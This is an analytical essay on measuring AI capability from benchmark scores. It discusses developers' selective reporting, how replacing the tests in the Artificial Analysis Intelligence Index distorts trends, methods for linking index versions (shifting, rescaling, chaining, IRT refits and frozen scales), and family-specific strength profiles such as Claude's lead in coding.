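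Even without hidden variants, luck probably inflates the top score on a leaderboard. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this inflation by repeatedly redrawing samples of a benchmark's tasks. Its corrections to the top score on 14 benchmarks range from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The method assumes a fixed set of models, so it can't correct for variants that nobody outside the company has seen.

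### Choosing the rivals

When Anthropic announced Claude 3 in 2024, it compared its scores with those OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. Chan found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both, although he thought Claude was slightly better in use. Comparing a model with an outdated rival misleads readers of the announcement, but it doesn't make a score matrix less accurate as long as the analyst assigns the scores to the right version.

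A less obvious bias comes from companies choosing the tests on which they report a rival's scores. Suppose two models are equally capable, and their scores vary independently and normally with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the first company shows only the tests that its own model won, that model's scores will be 2.8 points too high on average and its rival's 2.8 points too low, a false lead of 5.6 points. In a merged matrix, a model's own developer may therefore push its estimate up while competitors push it down. The two errors need not cancel, especially for a small company whose models appear in few competitors' tables.

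### What evaluators choose to run

Outside evaluators are selective too. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 release reports from developers with 183 evaluation sources published after release, most of them independent. The developers' reports were sparse on subjects such as bias, and outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. But only developers could report reliably on matters such as where their training data came from. The study is about social impacts, so its figures don't carry over to capability tests, but it shows that developers and outsiders can leave different gaps in their reports.

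For capability tests, much of this selection is probably harmless to an IRT fit. If an evaluator skips an easy test because a model has already done well on harder ones, the matrix already contains the scores that explain the gap. Selection becomes a problem if evaluators choose models for reasons related to the missing score itself, for example by testing a little-known model on cybersecurity only after hearing that the model is unusually good at it.

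### Good reasons for leaving a score out

A developer that suspects contamination may leave out the affected score, which makes the published record more accurate. But if the previous model's inflated score on the same test stays in the matrix, the new model's progress will look too small, so an analyst should remove the test for both models.

Tests can also stop being useful. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified after its own analysis concluded that the benchmark no longer gave a meaningful signal about software development. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, whose author wrote that analysis, also describes innocent reasons for changing test settings. For example, a team might plan ten runs, lose three to technical faults and report an average of five because the rest of the company is ready to launch. Anthropic averaged its SWE-bench Verified scores over 25 runs for Claude Opus 4.6 but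 over five for Opus 4.7.

Outsiders usually can't verify a developer's reason for dropping a benchmark, but they can check how consistently the developer applies it. If a company stops using a test for all its models at once, and explains why before releasing the next model, the decision probably didn't depend on that model's score. Dropping the test for one model and bringing it back for the next is more suspicious.

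### A correction that doesn't hold up

Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, mentions a systematic gap of about 6 to 11 points between capability scales built from self-reported scores and those built from third-party scores. This range is a weak basis for a standard correction to developers' reports, because the article doesn't show how Donahue derived it and related figures don't support it.

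The same article reports that developers overstate their scores by an average of 1.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.74). SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the project Donahue cites for this estimate, gives 5.0 points (interval 3.51 to 6.55). SPAR Research's *How We Built This* calls a difference of 0.2 points typical of the average. At a slope of 0.1 and scores near 50%, even 5.0 percentage points would amount to only 2 scale points.

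Part of the gap may come from differences between the scales. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 77 points apart on Donahue's self-reported scale and 24 points apart on the ECI, so a point on Donahue's scale represents a much smaller difference than a point on the ECI. This evidence doesn't justify subtracting 6 to 11 points, or any other fixed amount, from developers' results. All these comparisons use scores that developers published, so they don't measure the effect of withholding results.

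### What can an analyst do?

Comparing models only on tests that all their developers report assumes that those tests represent the abilities of interest, and that no developer influenced the list by withholding a bad result. A single developer can remove a test from the comparison by not reporting a score.

Repeating published tests removes luck and differences in set-up, but only running tests the developer didn't publish can reveal what was left out. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) demonstrates this with 66 public datasets. Gradient boosting was better than logistic regression on average, but someone could make logistic regression appear better by choosing which datasets to report. An inspector with a separate sample of datasets would detect the selection with high probability.

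To check the predicted scores in a score matrix, an evaluator could pick some of a developer's blank cells at random, rather than by convenience, and run those tests. If the results average 4 points below the predictions, the remaining predictions are probably too high by a similar amount. This assumes that the evaluator has access to the same model.

An analyst can also calculate bounds on how much the missing scores could change the result. Suppose V's developer published three of five scores, and W's published all five.

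| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Average of published scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 70% | 64% | 61% | – | – | 65.0% |
| W | 66% | 60% | 58% | 50% | 46% | 56.0% |

V's missing scores must lie between 0% and 100%, so its five-test average is between 195/5 = 39% and 395/5 = 79%. These bounds hold regardless of why the scores are missing, but they are too wide to show which model is better.

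If V is within 15 points of W on each missing test, its average is between 52.2% and 64.2%. If V's developer also left out the two tests because V did worse than W on them, the upper limit falls to 58.2%, but W's 56.0% is still inside the range. The most useful figure may be the break-even point. V leads by a total of 11 points on the three shared tests, so it falls behind overall only if it trails by an average of more than 5.5 points on the other two, and a reader can judge how plausible that is.

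Bounds also work for trends. If V's predecessor averaged 50% on all five tests, the gain in published averages is 15 points. Under the 15-point assumption, the real gain is between 2.2 and 14.2 points.

**Model the selection.** A selection model adds an equation for how the chance of publication depends on the score. Suppose a developer publishes 80% of its better-than-expected results and 40% of the others. If the two groups are equally common, two thirds of the published scores come from the better group. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the groups average 4.0 points above and below expectations, so the bias is:

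(2/3 × 4.0) − (1/3 × 4.0) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

Nobody outside the company knows the publication rates, here 80% and 40%. A statistical model can estimate them from the published scores, but only by assuming a shape for the full distribution, such as symmetry. If the true distribution is lopsided, the lopsidedness will be misread as selection. It is safer to try several publication rates and report how strong the selection would have to be to reverse a conclusion.

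To check whether a result depends on one company's reports, we can refit the scale several times, leaving out a different developer's reports each time. If Anthropic's lead disappears without Anthropic's own figures, the evidence for that lead is weak. But this test is reliable only if the remaining reports are sound. If all developers withhold their bad results to a similar extent, the estimates will barely move, and all of them will be biased. Leaving out a developer may also remove the only scores that link some models, so a large change in the estimates doesn't prove that the developer's reports were biased.

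Selective reporting is easiest to prevent by choosing the tests before anyone knows the results, as CAISI did. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that developers give outside auditors access to a model at least a week before release, and that the auditors commit to publishing the results at launch. But the developer would still choose which tests the auditors run, so it could try tests privately and request only those on which the model did well. The list of tests therefore needs to be fixed in advance too.

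A fixed list of benchmarks also gives developers a target to train for, so scores may rise faster than the abilities they are meant to measure. Keeping the test questions private reduces that risk, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them.

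## How does a trend survive when the benchmarks are replaced?

An index has to replace its tests over time, because models eventually master them. Replacing a test changes the index even if no model has changed. Suppose a model scores 90%, 80% and 40% on three benchmarks, for an average of 70%. The index's maker replaces the first benchmark, which is nearly saturated, with a harder one on which the same model scores 15%. The model's average falls to 45%. If its successor scores 25%, 88% and 55% on the new set, it averages 56%. A chart that still showed the older model at 70% would show a decline, although the newer model scores higher on all three tests in the new set.

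The blogger datamager ran into this problem with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis. The top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, even though the frontier had moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6.

### Ten months of the Intelligence Index

The index is a weighted average of about ten evaluations, which Artificial Analysis runs itself. These are the main changes it made between January and October 2026:

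| Version | Month | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| 4.1 | June | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, IFBench | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |
| 4.2 | September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| 4.3 | September | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA |
| 5.0 | October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 (hard subset) |

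GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase test professional work, SciCode tests scientific programming, and AA-LCR and GDP.pdf test reasoning over long documents. CritPt contains research-level physics problems, and AA-Omniscience contains factual questions, with a penalty for wrong answers. The two τ tests simulate customer service. None of the ten evaluations in version 4.0 remains in version 5 in its original form.

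Saturation and gaming were two reasons for the changes. According to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, GPT-5.2 had reached about 97% on AIME 2025 before Artificial Analysis removed the benchmark. To limit gaming, Artificial Analysis raised the share of the index based on private questions or answers from 20% in version 4.1 to 60% in version 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) says it had held back updates to keep the index stable during several major launches, but brought some forward because the frontier was moving quickly.

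The January change lowered every leading model's score, but not equally. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 73 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 on version 3. On version 4.0, they scored 48 and 49. Gemini fell 25 points and Claude fell 21, so subtracting the same number from every old score would not have produced the new ones. Claude's one-point lead on version 4.0 is too small to show that it was better.

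### A gap that grew from 3 points to 12

When Artificial Analysis launched version 5, it announced that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) had widened from 3 points to 12. That is the gap between Claude Opus 5.5, which leads version 5 with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has 46. But Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights. The best model with released weights scored 32, which makes the gap 26 points.

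The increase from 3 to 12 points can't mean that open models fell 9 points further behind in October. The gap was 9 points (53 to 44) when version 4.3 launched in September, according to figures that Artificial Analysis posted, so the 3-point gap must date from shortly before the switch. New models had therefore narrowed the gap on the old tests before the new tests widened it.

The scores for individual tests show where the 12 points come from.

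| Evaluation | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | at least 2.7 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

The best open model on FrontierCode scored 28%, so Kimi scored at most that, assuming Artificial Analysis counted it as an open model there, as it did elsewhere. These four evaluations, all new in version 5, make up half of the index but account for at least 11 of the 12 points. On the other half, the two models are nearly level, and Kimi has the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

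The wider gap therefore shows that Kimi is much weaker on these four tests. The older tests may have been too easy to show the difference, or developers of open models may have trained more heavily for well-known public tests. But the two tests with the widest gaps, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, are public too, so private questions can't be the whole explanation. The new tests may also require more of what Claude is good at.

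None of this shows whether open models are catching up. To find out, an analyst would need scores for older open and closed models on the version 5 tests. Even then, a 12-point gap on one version isn't four times as large as a 3-point gap on another, because a point represents a different amount of capability on each.

### Corrections, new editions and new graders

A new version of a benchmark can be anything from the same test with a few questions repaired to an entirely different test. For AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis revised faulty or ambiguous questions, removed saturated ones and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and cut the total from 6,000 to 3,000. Scores fell by 2 points on average but by a median of only 0.6, so most models' scores barely changed and a few fell a lot. Treating the two versions as one test would be roughly right for the typical model but badly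 wrong for some. Corrections can matter much more on a small test such as AA-LCR, where version 1.1 changed the answer key for 16 of the 100 questions.

HLE-Diamond is a new edition of Humanity's Last Exam. Its makers refined the questions and selected 1,000, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis previously used 2,158 text-only questions, but 272 of the new ones include images. A model that can't process images has to answer those from the text alone, and they still count towards its score. It could therefore fall behind on HLE-Diamond without being any worse at the old questions. An analyst should give an edition this different its own column in the score matrix.

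CritPt v2 corrects errors in the 70 problems, and Artificial Analysis now gives models a tool for running code. The index also counts only the 40 harder problems, leaving out the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts.

A benchmark's grading can change while its questions stay the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis moved τ³-Banking to a version with updated tasks and a better grader, because the old grader had misjudged some attempts in which the model recovered after something went wrong. It also replaced the AI models that graded three other tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that most models moved by less than a point on the index, and the largest gain was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. A new grader is the easiest change to handle, because an evaluator that has kept the old answers can regrade them without access to the old models. Artificial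 Analysis did this for every model on CritPt v2 in November.

### Dropping the questions that models can solve

Removing the questions that every existing model answers correctly puts those models at a disadvantage against later ones. The later models might have gotten some of those questions wrong.

Suppose model X is one of the seven used to select the CritPt subset, and model Y comes out later. Each solves 50 of the 70 problems. X must have solved all 30 of the removed problems, because that is why they were removed, so it solved 20 of the remaining 40. Suppose Y solved 25 of the removed problems and 25 of the remaining 40.

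| | All 70 problems | Removed 30 | Remaining 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 71% | 100% | 50% |
| Y | 71% | 83% | 62.5% |

X and Y score the same on the full test, but Y leads by 12.5 points on the subset because it keeps all of X's mistakes and leaves out five of Y's. The bias is small if later models also solve nearly all the removed problems. If Y had solved 29 of them, it would have solved 21 of the remaining 40, and its false lead would be only 2.5 points.

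The effect is stronger when a test's makers keep only questions that particular models got wrong. Suppose models A and B each solve 30 of 100 candidate questions, with 15 in common. If the makers discard everything A solved, A scores 0 out of 70 and B scores 15 out of 70, or 21%. Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions this way, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three models from OpenAI's o1 series. Artificial Analysis therefore discourages comparing these six models directly with others on the test. A trend line that starts with one of them starts too low and exaggerates the first gain.

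### Linking two versions

The most direct way to link two versions of an index is to run the same models on both. Between April and June 2026, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model on the Intelligence Index grew from 6 points to 16. Over the same period, the index moved from version 4.0 to 4.1 and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis has published scores on both versions for five models, in *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) and its announcement of version 4.1 (2026).

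| | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 52 | 44 | −8 |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro (open) | 54 | 42 | −12 |

GPT-5.5 led the best of these open models by 6 points on the old version and by 11 on the new one. So 5 of the 10 extra points came from the new tests, and the other 5 came from Fable 5, which scored 60 on version 4.1.

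It is harder to estimate what Fable 5 would have scored on version 4.0. The simplest method is to shift the scores by a fixed amount. If GPT-5.5 is the only link, we add 5 points and estimate 65. If Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only link, we add 11 and estimate 71. Averaging the two shifts gives 68.

But the two models also moved apart, from 3 points to 9, which suggests that version 4.1 stretches the scale as well as lowering it. Rescaling takes this into account by drawing a straight line through both models:

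old score = 60 + (3 / 9) × (new score − 55)

This gives Fable 5 a score of 60 + 5/3 ≈ 61.7. Its lead over GPT-5.5 on the old scale therefore ranges from 1.7 to 11 points, depending on the method.

Using all five models narrows the range. The average shift is 9.4 points, which puts Fable 5 at 69.4. The usual way to rescale with several models is to match their average and standard deviation on the two versions. The averages are 55.4 and 46, and the standard deviations are 3.13 and 5.24:

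old score = 55.4 + (3.13 / 5.24) × (60 − 46) ≈ 63.8

The two answers still differ by 5.6 points, partly because Fable 5 is stronger than all five linking models, so the calculation has to extend the line beyond the data. This will often happen with a newly released frontier model. Converting older models' scores to the new version is safer, because models both stronger and weaker than them may be available as links.

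### Chaining the links

Few models have scores on both the first and the last version of an index, so a long trend has to link each version to the next. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57 on version 4.0 in April 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on version 5 in October. If these scores are compared directly, the Opus line appears to have gained only one point in six months.

These published scores connect the two versions. They include Artificial Analysis's September results and the July score for Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, from *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The middle link combines scores from versions 4.1 and 4.1.1, which differ little.

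| Link | Models with both scores | Average shift | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 4.1 | The five models above | −9.4 | 1.3 |
| 4.1 to 4.3 | Fable 5 (60 → 50), Opus 5 (63 → 51), GPT-6 Astra (61.2 → 53), Kimi K3 (57 → 44), MiMo-V2.5-Pro (42 → 26) | −11.8 | 1.3 |
| 4.3 to 5 | GPT-6 Astra (53 → 57), GLM-5.3 (44 → 32) | −4.0 | 8.0 |

Adding the shifts converts Opus 4.7's score to version 5:

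57 − 9.4 − 11.8 − 4.0 = 31.8

By this estimate, the Opus line gained about 26 points rather than one. The errors combine as squares:

standard error = √(1.3² + 1.3² + 8.0²) ≈ 8.2 points

Nearly all of this comes from the third link. If it had been as good as the first, the standard error would have been about 2.3. A fixed shift can't describe the third link because its two models moved in opposite directions. GPT-6 Astra gained 4 points and GLM-5.3 lost 12, so their gap grew from 9 points to 25.

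Rescaling doesn't solve the problem either. The first two shifts put Opus 4.7 at 35.8 on version 4.3, well below both models in the third link. Extending the line through those two models would put Opus 4.7 at about 9 on version 5 and raise the Opus family's gain to 49 points. So we can be confident that the family improved by much more than one point, but we can't determine from these links whether it gained 26 points or 49.

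The standard error also assumes that mistakes at different links are independent. If every link made older models look 1 point too weak, for instance because each new version dropped questions those models could solve, three links would add 3 points of false progress. Using more models per link would not remove this error. Mistakes in rescaling multiply, so if each of three links stretches the scale 10% too much, the chain exaggerates every gap by 33% (1.1³ ≈ 1.33).

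To make a good link, evaluators need to run many models, from several developers and of different strengths, on both versions before the old one disappears. They don't always do this. The research group Globaia used the Intelligence Index for a chart of AI progress since 2023, but switched to the ECI in November 2026 because Artificial Analysis had re-scored only the newest models for version 5 of the index.

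### Refitting the whole history

A capability scale such as the ECI needs no separate links between old and new tests, because the method of Ho and colleagues fits them all together. A new benchmark adds a column to the score matrix. If all models do badly on it, their low scores mostly raise its estimated difficulty and hardly change the models' estimated capabilities. Old benchmarks can stay in the data after evaluators stop running them, so they continue to connect the older generations.

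The fit uses every connection at once, unlike a chain. A model with scores on GPQA Diamond and on a 2026 test links the two directly, whatever versions of an index came between them. But if an analyst puts scores from the original and corrected versions of a test in the same column, the difference between the versions will appear in the fit as a difference between models.

The drawback is that a model's value can change whenever Epoch AI recalculates the ECI with new results, even years after the model's release.

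### Freezing the past

The alternative is to treat published values as final and use them to place new tests on the same scale. To do this with Artificial Analysis' data, datamager recovered old leaderboards from the Internet Archive and replayed four versions of the Intelligence Index. The reconstruction uses item response theory (IRT) and anchors the scale to models, since a released model doesn't change. OpenAI's o1 is fixed at 1200, and on that scale GPT-4 Turbo scores 530, GPT-5 scores 1571 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the leader in summer 2026, scores 1900.

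When a new test arrives, the scores of models already on the scale determine its difficulty, and the test then helps to place newer models. In the earlier worked example, with a slope of 0.1, if a model fixed at 150 scores 50% on a new test, the test's difficulty is 150. A newer model that scores 73% on the same test is placed at 160, and the older model stays at 150.

Adding benchmarks therefore did not change the old values, but only because they were frozen, so this is not evidence that they are accurate. A more useful check was to measure the frozen models again with a new set of tests. Their values stayed within 1% of the frozen ones, according to datamager, while the same change of version moved Artificial Analysis' published scores by 30% on average. Even this check is probably too favourable, because the new tests will tend to reproduce the frozen values if those values helped to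 set the tests' difficulties.

A frozen scale also can't show a weakness that its tests don't measure. In the reconstruction, Kimi K3 scored 1846, 54 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and the gap between open and closed models was the smallest since the series began in 2023. All of the reconstruction's data predates version 5, which added the tests that separated Kimi K3.1 Pro from Claude Opus 5.5.

Because models and tests are on the same scale, datamager could estimate when each test would saturate. It expected τ³-Banking and SciCode to last beyond 2028, but Artificial Analysis dropped them in September and October 2026, replacing τ³-Banking to cover a broader range of business tasks. An analyst who waits for a test to saturate before collecting scores for a link may therefore be too late. The reconstruction's rules require at least three tests harder than the frontier and allow no test to account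 for more than 40% of the measurement. Only two tests were harder than the frontier when datamager published the reconstruction.

### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched its own continuous scale, the Progress Index, together with version 5. Its *AI Trends* page describes the scale as an IRT estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations, and shows each model at its best effort setting. The company now uses the Progress Index to chart progress over time, including comparisons between countries and between open and closed models, and to track what a given level of capability costs. The Intelligence Index is still its main ranking of current models.

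This division makes sense because a ranking of current models should use the tests that best distinguish them, while a trend has to connect new results to older ones. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, so the Progress Index should also avoid most of the selective reporting in developers' tables. But *AI Trends* doesn't say which values anchor the scale, or whether old values can change when new tests are added. Outsiders need to know both before they can compare figures from one month to the next.

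### Which kind of history is better?

Suppose a model's first tests happened to suit it, and the scale put it at 153 when later evidence points to 150. On a frozen scale, a new test on which it scores 50% gets a difficulty of 153, and a successor that scores 73% on that test is placed at 163. The 10-point gap between the two models is correct, but both are 3 points too high compared with models placed through other tests, and so is every later model that depends on the same link. A refit would move the older model to 150 and its successor to 160, but it would also change last year's chart, and anyone who had quoted 163 would have to explain the difference.

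Refitting is therefore better for estimating how fast capabilities have grown, as long as all the values come from the same fit. It helps if the index's maker keeps a dated copy of each fit, so that readers can distinguish new models' scores from revised scores for old models. Freezing is better when a score has to keep its meaning, for example in a contract or a regulation that applies to all models above a certain score.

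Artificial Analysis mixes the two in the Intelligence Index. Its AA-Briefcase test rates models by comparing their work, with a rating similar to those in chess, and the ratings can change as new models join. For the index, Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model, and converts it to a score:

score = (rating − 500) / 2000

Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812 converts to 65.6%, which adds 9.8 points to its total at a weight of 15%. If the published rating later rises to 1850, the total stays the same because the index froze the model's score when it joined. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, warns that for this reason a model's published category scores may not average to its official total. Freezing keeps totals stable, but two models with the same published rating today can have different scores in the index if they joined at different times.

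## Is one number enough to describe a model family?

Kimi K3.1 Pro was nearly level with Claude Opus 5.5 on half of the Intelligence Index and far behind on the other half. A single capability value averages over that difference. The average is still informative because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models, using pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A value of 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 that the orders were unrelated. Mathematics results therefore predict ranks on coding tests almost as well as they predict ranks on other mathematics tests. But models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises these correlations, so the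 ranking of current rivals probably varies more between benchmarks than these correlations imply.

### Scores that miss the prediction

A residual is a model's actual score minus the score predicted from its capability value. For a model with an ECI of 150, the fitted curves predict 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. If it actually scores 65% and 62%, its residuals are +6 and −10 percentage points. ARC-AGI has a much steeper curve, so the same difference in capability changes its score more. The curves predict 65% on WeirdML for a model at 153.1 and 62% on ARC-AGI for a model at 147.7. In capability points, the residuals are therefore +3.1 and −2.3, so the WeirdML residual is larger.

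Similar residuals across several models from one developer are more informative than a single residual, because a change of harness can produce one of that size. Ho and colleagues found such similarities in 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability value predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes its models more for code and less for tasks with images, and that Google DeepMind does the opposite.

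Residuals show only relative strengths. The fit places each model so that its positive and negative residuals roughly balance, so no family can score above its predictions on every benchmark. If Anthropic improved only Claude's coding, Claude's capability value would rise, and its unchanged GeoBench score would be further below the prediction.

### "Claudiness"

Principal component analysis looks for such patterns across all benchmarks at once. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation.

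If two benchmarks, say one for coding and one for mathematics, have the same spread and a correlation of 0.68, the first component is the sum of their scores and accounts for (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% of the variation. The second is the coding score minus the mathematics score and accounts for the other 16%. A model with a high value on the second component is better at coding than its overall level suggests.

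In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham applied this method to the scores behind the ECI. He used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest part of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so it is a measure of general capability. The second component had weights of both signs. These were the largest:

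| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Physics puzzles in pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

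Burnham first interpreted this component as skill at agentic tasks combined with weakness in vision and mathematics. A colleague who saw the list of models said the component was simply Claude. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, including Claude Opus 4 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five with the lowest values were all OpenAI models, so if the signs were reversed, the component could just as well be named after GPT.

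The evidence for this component is not strong. Burnham compared it with the components of random data of the same shape and found it borderline significant. Principal component analysis also needs a complete table, so he filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models. When those are other Claude models, the filled-in score repeats the family's pattern, which can make the family look more uniform than it is.

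### What can produce a second factor?

The component may reflect what developers choose to work on. Burnham thinks it matches the public impression of Anthropic's priorities, and that the company seems to be making Claude this way on purpose. He uses it to compare two explanations for why the first component is so strong. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Claude excels at agentic coding but is not equally good at advanced mathematics, which is a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. In the deep world, it is much safer to use a capability value to predict performance on a task that no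 developer has worked on.

Reporting habits could create a similar pattern. If a developer reports coding scores from its own well-tuned harness, its models will look especially strong at coding. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points on SWE-bench Pro when run in Claude Code, which is enough to produce a noticeable residual. Conversely, if Anthropic left out poor vision scores, Claude would look more evenly skilled than it is.

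The mix of benchmarks also matters, because a component appears only if several tests share it. Four of the seven benchmarks in the table test agents, so a difference in agentic skill could easily show up. A family's particular strength in chemistry would hardly register in a collection with one chemistry test. This may help explain why researchers disagree about how many abilities language models have. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two 2023 studies, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found a single general factor. It attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that are not diverse enough.

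### Separate scores for software, mathematics and cybersecurity

An analyst can also choose a field and estimate each model's capability from that field's benchmarks alone, instead of searching for hidden factors. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does this for software engineering (the SWE-ECI) and mathematics (the Math-ECI). Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and refits only the models' capabilities. If a model has a general ECI of 155 and a Math-ECI of 160, it does as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

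A model gets a domain score only if its adjusted score lies between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that domain. Because two benchmarks are few, Epoch AI also estimates how much the score depends on them. It takes about 1,000 sets of benchmark values from the general fit, resamples each model's benchmarks ten times for every set, and refits the model's capability each time. The 90% interval comes from these results, about 10,000 in total.

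Cybersecurity needs a different procedure because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI adds 34 of them and refits all the tests together before it calculates the Cyber ECI.

A domain score such as the Math-ECI can show whether one model family is improving at mathematics faster or slower than others, but not whether models in general have improved faster at mathematics than at software. If all models improved unusually fast at mathematics, their mathematics scores would rise more for each point of general capability, and the general fit would give the mathematics tests steeper slopes. The Math-ECI uses those slopes, so it would still rise at the same pace as the general index.

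Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that most generations of Claude had a higher SWE-ECI than general ECI, and that this advantage persisted in recent models. The weakness in math seemed to be fading, since the Math-ECIs of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general ECIs, while earlier models had larger gaps.

The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on the second version of FrontierMath Tier 4, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on that tier. Corrections to the test explain little of this jump. Opus may have taken the first version, on which faulty problems limited the possible score to about 60%, but even then it solved less than 17% of the sound problems. Weakness in math, one of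 the traits that defined "Claudiness" in 2025, had therefore disappeared within about a year.

### How the choice of tests decides who is ahead

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 show how a profile can affect a ranking. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these values:

| | General ECI | SWE-ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |
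| Astra's lead | +2 | −3 |

Astra also set a record in mathematics, with a Math-ECI of 170. Its overall lead therefore depends on how much weight the index gives to software.

A simplified calculation shows how many more software tests would reverse the order. Assume that both models have taken the same 12 benchmarks, that each benchmark counts equally, and that a general value is the average of the capabilities that the separate benchmarks indicate. Astra's lead of 2 points on average is then worth 12 × 2 = 24 points in total. Each new software benchmark with the usual result takes away 3 points:

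Astra's average lead = (24 − 3*n*) / (12 + *n*)

The models tie with eight new software tests, and Fable 5.1 leads with nine. In general, the order changes once the number of new software tests exceeds two thirds of the number of existing tests, regardless of how many existing tests already cover software.

The number of new software tests needed for a tie is very sensitive to rounding. The published values are whole numbers, so Astra's true lead could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points and its software deficit from 2 to 4. A tie could therefore take from 3 to 18 new tests. The real index also gives more weight to steep, precise benchmarks, so a few good software tests could affect it as much as many weak ones.

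A 2-point lead is also small compared with the index's uncertainty. The 90% intervals of the top models in the summer table extend about 3 points on either side. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 on October 23, 2 points above Lee's figure. That change is as large as the original gap, though Astra was still ahead of it, tied for first with Claude Opus 5.5.

The order of their successors also depends on the ranking. Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index in November 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall that month, although it described the model as bad at software engineering. Software engineering is only one of the 11 fields covered by the paper's 206 tasks, which also include chip design, biology, finance and law. The mix of fields probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since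 the two rankings also use different tasks within each field.

Artificial Analysis reports GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Fable 5.2 on two tests that were not in version 5 of its index at launch. Astra is rated 1318 and Fable 1271 on interactive 3D scenes, and Astra scores 79 and Fable 75 on a preliminary robotics test. Adding these tests to the index would help OpenAI.

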